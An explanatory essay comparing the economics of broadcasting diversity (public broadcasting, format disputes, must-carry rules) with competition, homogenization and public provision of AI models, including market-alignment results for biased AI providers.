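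The result probably applies better to ideas than to values, because users can often change the values a system expresses with a simple request. Someone who wants religious advice may only have to ask for it, but a designer may have to switch tools to get an unusual icon.

### From users to developers

Raghavan concludes that homogenization is unlikely to last in competitive markets, because developers will find it profitable to fill niches that existing tools leave open. This requires, among other things, that users lose something when their outputs resemble other people's. Job applicants and advertising writers do, but Raghavan points out that teachers who use AI to write homework problems don't, unless somebody posts the solutions online. Someone who asks whether to report a colleague's misconduct also loses nothing if others get the same advice. Competition among users therefore gives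 developers a reason to vary slogans and images but hardly any reason to vary moral judgments.

Developers could also meet the demand for variety without making their models different. Raghavan proves that a tool with a perfect ranking of outputs could keep the whole market, because users could vary their outputs by making the tool more random. The theory predicts more varied outputs, which may come from several distinctive models or from one model with a wide range.

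So far, developers do not seem to have responded by making each model's answers more varied. Qiu and colleagues found that newer models gave more similar answers than older ones when asked the same thing repeatedly, even though people were already using AI to compete. Perhaps too few customers care about variety, or developers have not yet learned how to provide it without more mistakes. Raghavan's model cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because it takes the tools as given and leaves out the cost of building them.

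Leaderboards may weaken the incentive further. Raghavan suggests that showing voters several answers at once, instead of two, might help distinctive models, because similar ones would split the vote. In the earlier example, where 170 of 1,000 voters preferred brief answers, a brief system won only 21% of its two-way contests. If the same voters chose among one brief system and five long ones, the brief system would come first, with about 183 votes to about 163 for each of the others.

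*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers that compete on a leaderboard based on users' preferences and decide how much to invest in each of several capabilities. It finds that competition can bring developers to similar levels of performance while their models remain meaningfully different. For example, two models might rank close together because one programs well and the other writes well. Close scores on a leaderboard are therefore weak evidence that two models duplicate each other. But models with different strengths don't necessarily suit different tastes, and these two could still give the same advice.

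### Platforms that choose from the same models

Many people use AI through a company that didn't build it. The design service Canva, for instance, includes image models from other developers. *Market Games for Generative Models* studies competition among such platforms. Each platform picks one model from a shared pool, and each user goes to the platform whose model suits them best. If several platforms tie for a user, they split that user's business. A platform's income is its number of users multiplied by how well its model suits them.

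The paper illustrates this with two platforms and two equally large groups of users, say, designers and teachers. The table shows how well each model suits each group.

| Group | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Teachers | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

If only models 1 and 2 exist, one platform uses model 1 and earns 0.45 from the designers, while the other uses model 2 and earns 0.40 from the teachers. The first platform would earn only 0.41 if it copied the second, so the platforms keep using different models. Model 1 stays in use even though its average score is much lower, because the designers prefer it.

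When model 3 becomes available, the first platform replaces model 1 with it, since designers like it slightly more. The second platform can now earn 0.40 by keeping model 2 and serving all the teachers, or 0.42 by adopting model 3 and splitting all users with the first platform. It switches, and the platforms become identical. The average quality that users get falls from 0.85 to 0.84, because designers gain 0.01 and teachers lose 0.03. If the second platform had kept model 2, the average would have risen to 0.855.

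A new model can therefore reduce variety by being good for everyone. For teachers, model 3 works like a common-denominator program, a second choice good enough to make their favorite unprofitable. The loss in this example is small, and because the scores are made up, they are not evidence of how often this happens. The example may describe platforms like Canva better than developers like OpenAI, since its platforms cannot adapt a model or offer two.

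The paper also claims that all platforms will settle on the same model if one group of users is large enough, and gives a minimum size that does not depend on the number of platforms, but its own assumptions do not support this. Suppose ten platforms use a model that scores 0.6 with 70% of users and 0.5 with the other 30%. By the paper's formula, 70% is enough to keep them all on that model, and each earns about 0.06. But a platform that switched to a model scoring 0.5 with the majority and 0.6 with the minority would win all the minority users and earn 0.18. As in Steiner's model, a large majority can keep two or three competitors offering the same thing, but it is unlikely to do so with ten.

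In simulations with versions of an image generator that each favored different subjects, adding a distinctive version raised the paper's main measure of diversity, while adding a strong version similar to existing ones lowered it. However, this measure mostly captures how evenly users are spread across platforms. Three platforms using the same model would split users equally and receive the best possible score, so the measure cannot detect the kind of duplication that worried Steiner.

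The paper also considers a developer who trains a new image model to win users from existing ones. In one simulation, the new model displaced the best of the old ones and served users better on average but produced a narrower range of subjects.

### Providers that want to influence their users

The models so far assume that companies care about how many customers they have, but companies may also care about what those customers do. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who gets advice from AI models owned by drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants the doctor to prescribe its drug.

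Suppose half the patients do best on drug X and half on drug Y. The right drug is worth 0.6 to the doctor and the wrong one 0.5. Each company adds 0.2 to that value when the doctor prescribes its drug and subtracts 0.2 when the doctor prescribes the rival's. The table gives the average result for each of them.

| Advice the doctor follows | Doctor | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always X | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
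| Always Y | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| The right drug for each patient | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the doctor relies on company X's biased model, company Y can attract the doctor by offering honest advice, which raises Y's result from 0.35 to 0.60. Company X can do the same if the doctor relies on company Y. Biased advice is therefore unstable, even though neither company shares the doctor's aims.

This works because the companies' biases cancel out, so the average of their values in every row equals the doctor's. In general, the condition is that some weighted average of the providers' values comes close to the user's. If U₁ to Uₖ measure how much each of k providers values an outcome and u measures how much the user values it, there must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

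|w₁U₁ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

for every action the user might take and every possible state of the world. Collina and colleagues call this market alignment. When it holds and the user picks the single provider that helps most, the user's result in any stable outcome is at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which matter only for the proof.

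The providers do have to respond to each other. In another example, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer whose interests add up exactly to the judge's. If each prepares as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defense lawyer reveals only part of the truth. The judge's average result is then 1.67, compared with 2.00 with full information.

Collina and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of biased models could match a user's values. They asked one model to judge 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 differently worded versions of its instructions, and compared the results with its judgments under the original instructions, which stood in for a human's. The best weighted average of the versions had about half the error of the best single version. In a second test, which tried to match average human ratings of films, the best weighted average reduced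 the error by more than 70%. An unweighted average of the model's film ratings did worse than the best single version, so the weights mattered. Both tests used versions of a single model, so they are weak evidence about real companies with different interests.

The theory also assumes that users can tell which provider helps them most. A doctor can compare patients' results, but someone who wants moral advice may prefer the model that flatters them, and competition would then reward flattery.

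### Why personalization matters

A doctor is a single user with one set of values. Collina and colleagues' result on tailored models comes from a sequel about many users who want different things. Tailoring matters there because a provider may want to help one user but not another.

Suppose Ann and Ben would both benefit from a fact that two AI companies know. Company 1 gains 1 if Ann learns it but loses 3 if Ben does. Company 2 gains 1 if Ben learns it but loses 3 if Ann does. If each company must give everyone the same answers, it would lose 2 overall by revealing the fact, so both may keep quiet. Neither user then learns the fact, even though Company 1 would gain from telling only Ann and Company 2 would gain from telling only Ben.

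If the companies can personalize their answers, company 1 tells Ann and company 2 tells Ben. Both are worse off than if they had both kept quiet, but neither would gain by going back to silence on its own. Collina and colleagues prove that, if a version of the market alignment condition holds for each user separately, personalization gets every user close to what a perfectly aligned provider could offer using information that all the relevant providers share.

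Personalization also protects users from being harmed when others arrive. In one example, a provider tells its only user everything until a second user arrives, whom it wants to keep uninformed. Because it must treat them alike, it stops informing either of them, and the first user's result falls from 1 to two thirds. Like Waldfogel's apple eaters, the first user loses because someone else arrived. A provider that could personalize would have kept informing the first user.

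The provider of a model that anyone can download doesn't know who is using it, but the model can be made to ask. Collina and colleagues show that asking users who they are can work almost as well as personalization if each provider benefits when any of its users does better. Asking wouldn't help Ann, because Ben could pretend to be her and company 1 would still prefer to say nothing. When the researchers compared models' answers with American survey data, this stricter condition fitted about 30% to 40% worse than the one for personalized models, although the two errors are not directly comparable.

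### If every provider errs in the same way

All these guarantees depend on providers having different biases. Suppose a cheap generic drug would be best for many of the doctor's patients, but both companies prefer either branded drug to it. Any weighted average of their values then undervalues the generic, and neither company gains by recommending it. Adding a third company with a branded drug would not help. The doctor would need a provider that profits from the generic drug or from giving honest advice.

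Collina and colleagues describe one way enough variety could arise without anyone planning it. If every developer aims at the user's values but misses in a random direction, the errors cancel out as the number of developers grows. By their formula, with ten possible actions and ten possible states of the world, 415 developers are enough for a 95% chance that the simple average is within 0.1 of the user's values. Fewer may be enough in practice, especially with well-chosen weights, but only a few companies build leading models.

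The errors must also be independent, and AI developers' errors probably aren't, because their models learn from much of the same text and sometimes from one another. If three models agree with a statement 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, no mixture of them can match a group that agrees 60% of the time. Mixing the largely secular defaults that Zhang, Milli and colleagues found couldn't produce a traditional answer either. In the survey data that Collina and colleagues used, very conservative Americans were consistently the hardest ideological group to match.

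However, a model's default answers are only a rough guide to what its developer wants. A company whose model gives secular answers by default may have no objection to religious ones. If enough people would pay for religious advice, the company could profit from providing it even if the market alignment condition failed. Whether those users were served would then depend on how many of them there were and how much they would pay, much as it did for pay television audiences in Spence and Owen's model.

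## Did public broadcasting supply what the market left out, and could public AI?

In the town of 1,000 listeners, a classical station would cost $100 and be worth $400 to its 80 fans, but advertisers would pay only $16 to reach them. The town council could pay for the station by charging every listener ten cents. A broadcaster whose income doesn't depend on audience size can serve tastes that are rare, or strong but unprofitable. Mark Armstrong and Helen Weeds discuss this general argument in a chapter of *The Economic Regulation of Broadcasting Markets* (Seabright and von Hagen, 2007).

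A public broadcaster can also afford expensive programs. If a quiz show and a period drama would attract the same audience, a station funded by advertising will make the quiz show because it is cheaper. Armstrong and Weeds expected such stations to neglect the arts, religion, regional programs and current affairs for similar reasons. Some programs also help people who never watch them, for example when a viewer learns first aid from a medical drama and uses it on a stranger.

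The council would need to know which neglected tastes are worth serving. The talk station, for example, would cost more than it was worth. Audience figures don't measure how much people value free programs, and surveys are unreliable. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Public Television* (Poort and Baarsma, 2016) cites a British survey in which 2,257 people valued the BBC at between £18 and £24 a month, yet only 60% of households said they would subscribe at £13. Either some people valued the BBC far more than others, or their answers about imaginary payments were unreliable.

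### Objections to public broadcasting

The 920 people who never listen to classical music may object to paying for it. To keep their support, the public station may start playing country, duplicating the commercial station. The BBC faced this pressure. Its main income is a licence fee on households with a television, which was £131.50 in 2006–07, and Armstrong and Weeds report that people accepted the fee less readily as they watched less of the BBC. Critics accused the BBC of lowering its standards to compete with the commercial channel ITV for ratings. *Public Television and Pluralistic Ideals* (Goodman and Price, 2008) describes the same problem in the United States, where people ask whether popular public programs duplicate the market and what purpose unpopular ones serve.

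A public broadcaster may also serve people who already have plenty of choice. The economist Ronald Coase said that the early BBC gave the lower classes what they ought to have and the educated classes what they wanted. Poort and Baarsma found no robust difference in income between the audiences of public and commercial programs in the Netherlands in 2011, although the public news and sports broadcaster NOS attracted richer viewers. This is some evidence against Coase's complaint, but income is only a rough guide to education, and the Dutch public channels showed a lot of popular entertainment.

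Governments that fund a broadcaster may try to influence it. Armstrong and Weeds warn that a centrally controlled system may favor what the government wants people to see over what is good for them. American public broadcasters faced threats to their federal funding every year.

In Armstrong and Weeds's model, an improved public channel leads a rival subscription channel to lower its quality. Defenders of public broadcasting sometimes argue the opposite, that a good public channel forces its rivals to improve. The subscription channel in the model chooses the quality v = s/γ, where s is its share of the audience and γ measures how quickly better programs become more expensive. If an improved public channel reduces its rival's share from 50% to 40%, the rival lowers its quality by a fifth, because it has fewer viewers to pay for improvements. The model has only two channels and assumes that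 all viewers care equally about quality, so real rivals might respond differently.

Their most serious objection is that technology has weakened the original case for public broadcasting. Once stations could charge viewers and carry hundreds of channels, serving many minority tastes became profitable. Goodman and Price list Discovery, History and Nickelodeon among the cable channels that began offering the kinds of programs public television had provided. The Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, notes that even new episodes of *Sesame Street* came to air first on HBO, a subscription network. But a program that survives commercially can still reach fewer people than it would if it were free. If the BBC had charged a subscription of £13 a month, 40% of British households would apparently have gone without it, although serving them would have added almost nothing to its costs.

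### Four ways to organize it

Countries have designed public broadcasting in very different ways.

| Design | Main source of money | Intended role |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | Licence fee | Programs for everyone, including entertainment |
| US public television | Donations, companies, states and some federal money | Programs for audiences the market neglects |
| Channel 4 (UK) | Advertising | Innovation and experiment |
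| Dutch associations | State funding | Programs for each association's members |

The BBC's breadth gives most people a reason to support it, but also puts it in conflict with commercial channels. In the analogue era, it could place a serious program between two popular ones and expect many viewers to stay. This worked less well once viewers could choose among hundreds of channels. Richard Eyre, who ran ITV, compared public broadcasting to free school milk, which "doesn't work when the kids go and buy Coca-Cola".

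American public television has a narrower purpose. The Public Broadcasting Act of 1967 encouraged programs for "unserved and underserved audiences", particularly children and minorities. When Goodman and Price wrote, about 350 local stations did this work, and only about 15% of the system's money came from the federal government. Goodman and Price think the strongest justification for public television was its children's programs, which were popular, but the market supplied too few of them. Stations also differed somewhat from one another because they had many sources of money. For example, a New York station raised part of the cost of a program on teenage violence directly from viewers.

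Channel 4 is a public corporation that sells advertising, but British law requires it to show innovation, experiment and creativity. In return, it received its frequencies for free. This subsidy was valuable while there were few channels, because each could earn high profits from advertising. As digital television added competitors, the subsidy lost value and could no longer pay for as many unprofitable programs. Regulators also find it hard to judge whether a program is innovative enough.

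The Dutch system is the most relevant to differences in values. Its broadcasting associations, set up around 90 years before Poort and Baarsma's study, each originally represented a religious or political group. The government traditionally divided money and airtime according to how many members each association had. A group could therefore get programs that reflected its outlook without persuading a national broadcaster to adopt that outlook. But these groups later became less distinct, and the share of households that belonged to an association fell from 62% in 1992 to 46% in 2014. In 2012 the minister for culture decided to stop using membership numbers to divide the budget.

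### Did public channels widen the range?

Public channels in Europe usually offered a somewhat wider mix of programs than their main commercial rivals. Léon (2007), in *Commercialisation and Programming Strategies of European Public Television*, compared the leading public and commercial channels in 14 European Union countries, using 1,747 prime-time programs from one week in September 2003 and one in September 2004.

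| Type of program | Share on public channels | Share on commercial channels |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction series | 17.0% | 32.3% |
| Daily news | 23.2% | 24.2% |
| Documentaries | 8.1% | 2.3% |
| Reality shows | 2.2% | 8.3% |

Léon used the top-three index that Einstein applied to American networks. A higher score means more variety. Public channels averaged 38.6 and commercial channels 31.7. The gap was especially large in Britain, where BBC1 scored 53.8 and ITV 23.2, but commercial channels scored higher in Austria, Belgium, Greece, Italy and Spain.

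The Greek result shows that an index for one channel cannot measure how much that channel adds to what the others offer. The public channel ET1 had the lowest score of any public channel, 12.2, because 59% of its prime-time programs were documentaries. Its commercial rival scored 41.4, but only 11% of its programs were documentaries. A viewer who wanted a documentary had much more to watch because of ET1, even though its schedule was narrow. Léon also left out the public broadcasters' second channels, which often carried more information and educational programs, so the study probably understates the difference between the public and commercial sectors.

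Wurff (2005), in *Competition, Concentration and Diversity in European Television Markets*, looked at programs throughout the day in eight countries in the late 1980s and 1990s. Wurff found that public broadcasters raised diversity above the level a competitive market would have supplied. But commercial competition was moderate in most of these countries, and it helped produce a varied supply that matched what audiences wanted.

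It is harder to tell whether public channels changed their rivals. Léon found that commercial channels showed as much daily news as public ones, and suggests they wanted to look respectable. News could also attract large audiences, so they might have shown it anyway. Commercial channels may also have influenced public ones. Léon cites a Finnish study in which entertainment's share of prime time rose from 35% to 48% between 1980 and 1992 as competition grew. German researchers disagreed about whether public and commercial channels were becoming more alike.

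### Was it worth the money?

Poort and Baarsma estimated the value of Dutch public television in 2011 from how people used their time. They assumed an average hour of viewing was worth €0.30 more to a viewer than the next best use of that hour. They adjusted this figure for each program, using measures such as viewers' quality ratings and how many people recorded the program to watch later. The total was €927 million a year, compared with €798 million in subsidies, which also paid for radio and websites.

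The result depends heavily on the assumed €0.30 an hour. At about €0.26, the benefits would only equal the subsidy. Poort and Baarsma also point out that a positive return would not by itself justify the subsidy, because commercial channels would have provided some benefits without it. Viewers' quality ratings are better evidence for the public channels, because viewers rated their programs higher than commercial ones even after the researchers allowed for differences such as genre.

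The method is less suited to judging whether minorities got what they wanted. The program with the highest estimated value per episode was *Farmer Wants a Wife*, a dating show on public television. Average quality ratings ranged only from 6.0 to 8.7, so they could hardly show that a small audience valued its program ten times as much as other people valued theirs. A public broadcaster could do well on this measure by competing for the majority.

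### Public radio and its commercial rivals

American public radio supplied what the market left out in some places and displaced commercial stations in others. *Public Radio in the United States* (Berry and Waldfogel, 1997) found evidence that public stations crowded out commercial classical stations in large markets and, to a lesser extent, commercial jazz stations. The study covered 165 markets and found no sign that public and commercial news programs were substitutes, according to NBER's summary, *Does Public Radio Compete with Commercial Radio?* (1998).

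Most government subsidies went to stations without a commercial competitor in their format, but about a quarter supported stations that competed directly with existing commercial ones. Public stations may also have kept some commercial stations from operating. The researchers estimated that about a third of the public money for classical and jazz stations went to markets where commercial stations would otherwise have provided similar programming.

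This pattern fits Waldfogel's work on market size. A small city may have too few classical fans for any commercial station, so a public one adds a format. A large city may have enough fans for one station but not two, so the public station may replace the commercial one. Subsidies would then add more variety in small cities. But Berry and Waldfogel did not conclude that the money spent in large cities was wasted, because they had not measured how similar the stations' programs were. Two classical stations might differ as much as the rock stations whose playlists Sweeting compared.

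Commercial classical radio later shrank further, from 40 stations in 1998 to 28 in 2005, according to a research note from the US National Endowment for the Arts. The stations' average audience fell by 26% over the same period. Public stations may have contributed to the decline, but owners also had other reasons to change formats, as the Atlanta case showed. Whatever the cause, classical listeners came to depend more on public radio.

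### After federal funding ended

In July 2025, President Trump signed a law that ended six decades of federal funding for American public media. A year later, *Rage-giving, innovation and cuts* (Folkenflik, 2026) described both reinvention and anxiety at stations. South Dakota Public Broadcasting had cancelled a public affairs show and laid off its host, Lori Walsh. Listeners then donated enough for Walsh to return as a podcaster.

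Walsh's return shows that a small audience with strong preferences can sometimes save what it values. Donors can give according to how much they care about a program, whereas advertisers had no reason to pay according to how much listeners cared. But donations also depend on what people can afford, and people can listen without giving. A program for poor families might matter a lot to its audience and still raise little. A podcast also reaches mainly those who look for it, while people can come across a broadcast by accident.

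We can't tell from one host's experience how much programming the country lost. Goodman and Price reported in 2008 that federal money made up 15% of public television's income, which suggests that most of that income could survive the cut. But 15% was an average, and a station in a rich city could replace federal money more easily than one with a small or poor audience. Berry and Waldfogel's results suggest that public radio added most in the smaller markets.

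### Where public AI could fill a gap

Public AI means AI models or services funded and governed for public purposes instead of profit. The economic case for it is easiest to make for small languages. Suppose again that bringing a language up to standard costs $2 million and that a company could earn only $1 million from its 50,000 speakers. If the improvement is worth $50 to each speaker, it is worth $2.5 million in total, and a public grant of $1 million would make it possible. As with the talk station, the subsidy would be a mistake if speakers valued the improvement at only $30 each.

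The case is less clear for values. The models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested could give more traditional answers on request, so some users may need better settings more than a new model. A government would also find it awkward to decide which religious or political outlooks its model should express. It might choose cautious, neutral answers that offend few voters but would not help someone who wants comfort that draws on their faith.

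The old Dutch system suggests a way around this problem. A public body could pay for one capable base model and then give religious, political or cultural groups money in proportion to their membership to adapt it. Because adapting a model is cheap, even small groups could take part. But someone would have to decide which groups qualified, and a person with unusual views who belonged to no group would gain nothing.

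A government could also pay for improvements without owning a model. British reformers proposed an "Arts Council of the Air" that would commission programs from whichever broadcasters made the best offers. Its AI counterpart could commission Basque training text, or human ratings that include people with traditional values, and let every developer use them. Meta's researchers published a resource of this kind, the Community Alignment dataset. This approach could improve the models people already use, but developers could ignore the data.

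### Apertus and OpenEuroLLM

In September 2025, two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, one of the best-known public models. It came in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. The developers published its weights and documented its training data and methods. The training text covered more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, and about 40% of it was in languages other than English.

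OpenEuroLLM, which began in 2025, brings together about 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centers to build open models for the European Union's official languages. Its budget is €37.4 million, less than a twentieth of what the Netherlands alone spent on public broadcasting in 2011 and far less than a leading AI system costs to build. Its scale is closer to that of American public television than to that of the BBC, and it is more likely to fill gaps than to compete with the leading companies at everything.

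Apertus adds to source diversity because its developers answer to different institutions than developers at OpenAI or Google do. Its mix of languages could also add to content diversity, but a model can know a language well and still express the same values in it as other models do. Researchers could test whether Apertus adds content diversity by giving it the requests that Zhang, Milli and colleagues used and checking whether its default answers suit people whom the commercial models' default answers do not.

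### A new supplier with familiar answers

Public funding removes the need to chase customers, but other causes of similarity remain. Fortier and colleagues found that models used particular metaphors disproportionately often even before post-training, and a public model trained on much of the same web text may do so too. If its developers also choose answers by average ratings, the model may still serve the majority's preferences at the expense of others.

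The Allen Institute shows how this can happen. It is a nonprofit, not a government project, and has no shareholders demanding that it reach the largest audience. But it trained its Olmo 3 models partly on the output of companies' models, and Olmo 3 shares some of those models' habits, such as the lighthouse stories.

A tight budget may make this more likely. Output from an existing model is usually cheaper than thousands of new answers from human writers, so a public developer that wants to match commercial models quickly has good reason to train on their output. Researchers could perhaps inspect the resulting model's training data, or a hospital could run it on its own computers, but it would add a supplier without necessarily adding variety to the answers.

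### Would people use it?

A public model also needs users, so Eyre's remark about school milk applies here. Even people who prefer its advice may choose ChatGPT for its other abilities. The BBC had the advantage of starting as a monopoly, while Apertus appeared after hundreds of millions of people had begun using commercial chatbots.

Unlike a broadcast, a free chatbot also costs more to run as more people use it. If each user's answers cost $2 a month, five million users would cost $120 million a year. The service might have to limit use just as it became popular. Publishing the model's weights avoids part of this cost, because other organizations can run the model themselves. People may then use Apertus inside another product without knowing it, so visits to a public chatbot would not show how widely the model is used.

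Total use would be a poor measure of a public assistant's success. Suppose one assistant attracts a million people who were already happy with ChatGPT, while another serves 20,000 Basque speakers who had no good assistant in their language. Funding based on user numbers would favor the first and push public developers toward the majority that commercial companies already serve. To judge what the second adds, funders would have to ask its users what they used before and how much better the new answers are.

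## What did must-carry and format rules achieve, and what would be the AI counterpart?

Instead of running a station or building an AI model itself, a government can tell private companies what to offer. It can regulate content, for example by making a station keep playing classical music. It can also regulate access, by making a cable company carry other people's channels regardless of what they show. American officials gave up on content rules for music radio, but they have made cable companies carry local stations for most of the time since the 1960s.

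### The sale of WEFM

The Atlanta ruling of 1970 did not settle how far the FCC had to go to save an unusual format, and that question soon arose in Chicago. WEFM had played classical music since 1940. Its owner, Zenith, ran it without commercials for more than two decades before starting to sell advertising in 1966. Zenith reported losing almost $2 million over the next six years, and in 1972 the proposed buyer, GCC Communications, announced that it would switch the station to rock. A listeners' committee asked the FCC to stop the sale. According to Brenner, the committee disputed whether Chicago had another classical station and whether WEFM's losses came from the music or from bad management. The FCC dismissed the petition.

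In 1974 the D.C. Circuit reversed that decision and required a closer look at such sales. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. WNCN Listeners Guild* (1981) summarizes the test that emerged. The FCC could skip a hearing only if at least one of these conditions held:

- The change had not caused "significant public grumbling".
- Too few people preferred the format for the available frequencies to accommodate it.
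- The area had an adequate substitute.
- The format would lose money even under efficient management.

Because of the last condition, the test could not have helped the 80 classical fans in the town of 1,000, whose station would lose money however well someone ran it. The test protected only formats that could cover their costs but earned less than another format would, as Commissioner Cox believed was true of WGKA in Atlanta.

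The WEFM hearings took 18 days and produced 3,120 pages of transcript. The judge who conducted them for the FCC found that other Chicago stations were adequate substitutes. In October 1977, before the FCC had finished reviewing the case, the committee and GCC settled. GCC agreed to pay $60,000 of the committee's legal costs and to give money and WEFM's record library to two other stations for their classical programs. Five years of litigation had therefore improved classical music on other stations but had not stopped WEFM from changing hands.

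### Why officials could not define a unique format

By then the FCC had said it wanted to leave formats to the market. In a 1976 policy statement, it explained that judging a format change would mean classifying the old and new formats, deciding whether the old one was unique, and weighing one group's loss against another's gain.

Even classifying formats was hard. The D.C. Circuit had asked whether a "fine arts" station could replace a classical one. It added that nineteenth-century and twentieth-century classical music might count as separate formats, because losing either would reduce diversity. By that standard, a Brahms station and a Stravinsky station in the same city have different formats, though they would duplicate each other if all classical music were one format. An industry yearbook listed 31 main formats, but its "progressive" category included hard rock, folk and "underground"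 music, while polka had its own category.

Station owners could also exploit whatever definition the FCC chose. Brenner predicted that they would describe their formats as vaguely as possible, so that they could change the music without admitting it. They might also avoid unusual formats for fear that they couldn't drop them later. WEFM's manager told Brenner that other stations were refusing to try classical music because of the 1974 ruling. But the evidence that the ruling discouraged experiments is weak. The manager was not a neutral witness, and the D.C. Circuit pointed out that the FCC's own staff study showed stations still developing varied formats after 1974.

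The FCC also had few ways to rescue a format. Stations did not need its permission to change their music, so the issue came before the FCC only when an owner sold the station or renewed its license. In a sale, the law barred the FCC from considering whether a different buyer would serve the public better. It could block a sale to a rock broadcaster, but that left the station with an owner who wanted to sell it.

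The D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's policy in 1979, and the Supreme Court restored it by seven votes to two in 1981. The justices decided that the FCC could reasonably trust the market more than its own judgment about how much people valued each format, but they did not conclude that the market gives listeners what they want. The FCC had also argued that variety among stations with the same format mattered, and Sweeting later found from playlists that such stations could differ a great deal.

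Officials still regulated some programming. Under the fairness doctrine, which lasted until 1987, the FCC could make a station add material so that it covered opposing views on public issues. The FCC considered this a much smaller intrusion than rejecting almost everything a station planned to play.

### Must-carry and the Supreme Court

Access rules avoid having to define formats, because officials only have to decide who is entitled to a channel. By 1992 at least 60% of American households had cable, and nearly every town had just one cable company. That company could refuse to carry a local station that competed with it for advertising. The FCC had introduced must-carry rules in the 1960s, but courts struck them down in the 1980s. Congress revived them in the 1992 Cable Act, which made all but the smallest cable systems reserve up to a third of their channels for local commercial stations.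 A station could give up its guaranteed place and try to negotiate a payment instead.

Cable companies objected that the law violated their freedom of speech. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that the rules did not favor any station because of its views, so the government had to meet only an intermediate standard, by showing that the rules served an important purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. Cablevision (2010) later asked the Court to reconsider the issue, complaining that it had to carry stations against its editorial judgment, in place of programs its customers preferred.

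But the justices wanted more evidence. As the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1995) explains, the government had to show that cable companies would otherwise refuse significant numbers of stations, and that those stations would then fail or get much worse.

The evidence on the second point was mixed. Between the end of the old rules and the new law, 31 stations went off the air but 263 started. The U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld the law in 1997 by five votes to four, because it asked only whether Congress had made a reasonable prediction. All five justices in the majority accepted the argument that the law protected the 40% of households without cable. If local stations lost their cable viewers, they would lose advertising, and people who relied on an antenna might lose the stations altogether. Justice Breyer, who cast the deciding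 vote, did not accept the argument that the law also prevented unfair competition. Must-carry thus survived mainly as a way to protect households without cable, rather than to give cable subscribers more variety.

### Who gained and who lost

Local stations gained 5,880 cable channels, about 1.2% of the national total, and 87% of those channels had been empty. Of 11,628 cable systems, 94.5% dropped no services, and the rest dropped an average of 1.22 each, or about 780 altogether. The cable companies replied that these averages hid crowding, since half of all systems, with two thirds of subscribers, had no spare channels.

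It is less clear that the stations added much to what viewers could watch. The Federal Trade Commission's *Reply Comment of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1991) examined what cable companies had done when they were free to choose which stations to carry. About 80% of cable systems had not refused any station that the old rules would have protected. Of 595 refusals of network stations, 417 were of stations from a different viewing area, which probably repeated much of what a closer station showed. Of 485 refusals of independent commercial stations, 191 were of stations whose audience was too small for a rating. The staff thought the cable companies were mostly choosing what their customers wanted.

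The Supreme Court relied on contrary evidence that stations added through must-carry had ratings at least as high as the cable programs they replaced. Both findings may be correct, because many cable channels had tiny audiences too. But ratings don't measure how much a channel's viewers would miss it.

*fX Affects C-SPAN's Viewership* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports that Brian Lamb, chairman of C-SPAN, a cable channel that broadcasts congressional proceedings, blamed the 1992 law for 2.5 million subscribers losing some or all of the channel's programs. Another 1.1 million were about to lose some or all of them because cable companies needed space for fX, a new Fox channel that showed reruns of *Dynasty*. Must-carry did not cause those further losses, because Fox had used the law's other option, negotiation, and had let cable companies carry its local stations in return for a place for fX.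 LLRX, a legal research site, reports that about 8 million subscribers lost all or part of C-SPAN between 1993 and 1996, though most later got it back.

Must-carry protected separate suppliers, whether or not they supplied anything different. Its supporters had promised that it would protect local news, but *Cable Television*, a chapter of an FCC report, found that about 30% of local stations broadcast none. The law still guaranteed those stations a place on cable.

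Leased access rules also required cable companies to reserve up to 15% of their channels for independent programmers willing to pay. One programmer estimated that reaching 50 million customers this way would cost $1 billion a year. The average cable system carried only 0.7 leased channels, so the right to buy access did little for programmers who could not afford it.

### From carriage to prominence

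Other countries have used must-carry for different purposes. *Exploring Must-Carry for News in the Platform Economy*, a paper by Radsch and Schiffrin for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, compares eight countries and the European Union. Brazilian pay-television companies must distribute 16 free channels. Taiwan's cable companies must carry public channels, particularly those with programs in indigenous languages. Canada regulates both access and content by combining guaranteed carriage with quotas for Canadian programs.

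Must-carry rules do less good when people can choose among thousands of programs, because they may not notice the ones the law protects. Some governments have therefore turned to prominence rules, which make protected channels easy to find. Britain applies such rules to its public service channels, and South Africa is moving toward what officials call "findability". Australia regulates the makers of smart televisions as well as broadcasters.

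Radsch and Schiffrin point out that prominence burdens a platform more than carriage does. Storing one more news story costs almost nothing, but putting it at the top of the screen pushes something else down, perhaps an advertisement. Prominence rules also give officials more power. Radsch and Schiffrin say that in some countries, politically controlled regulators have used visibility rules to control information and undermine independent journalism.

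The European Media Freedom Act offers weaker protection. Very large platforms must notify qualifying news outlets and give them at least 24 hours to respond before removing their content. This keeps a story available without making anyone more likely to see it. Radsch and Schiffrin ask whether must-carry should also apply to large language models, but don't answer. An AI rule could take at least three forms.

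| What the rule would require | Closest broadcasting rule | Closest action in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain sources in AI answers | Must-carry for local stations | A proposal to include local media in AI licensing |
| Rival assistants on a dominant platform | Leased access to cable | European competition cases about WhatsApp |
| Several viewpoints from one model | The fairness doctrine | An American order on AI that federal agencies buy |

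### Carrying certain sources in answers

AI companies pay some large publishers to use their journalism, but they have mostly left out local newspapers, ethnic media and outlets in languages other than English. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Radsch proposes "explicit inclusion requirements for local and independent media" and compares them to must-carry. The proposal concerns which outlets get licensing deals, so a further rule would be needed to make models use the licensed material.

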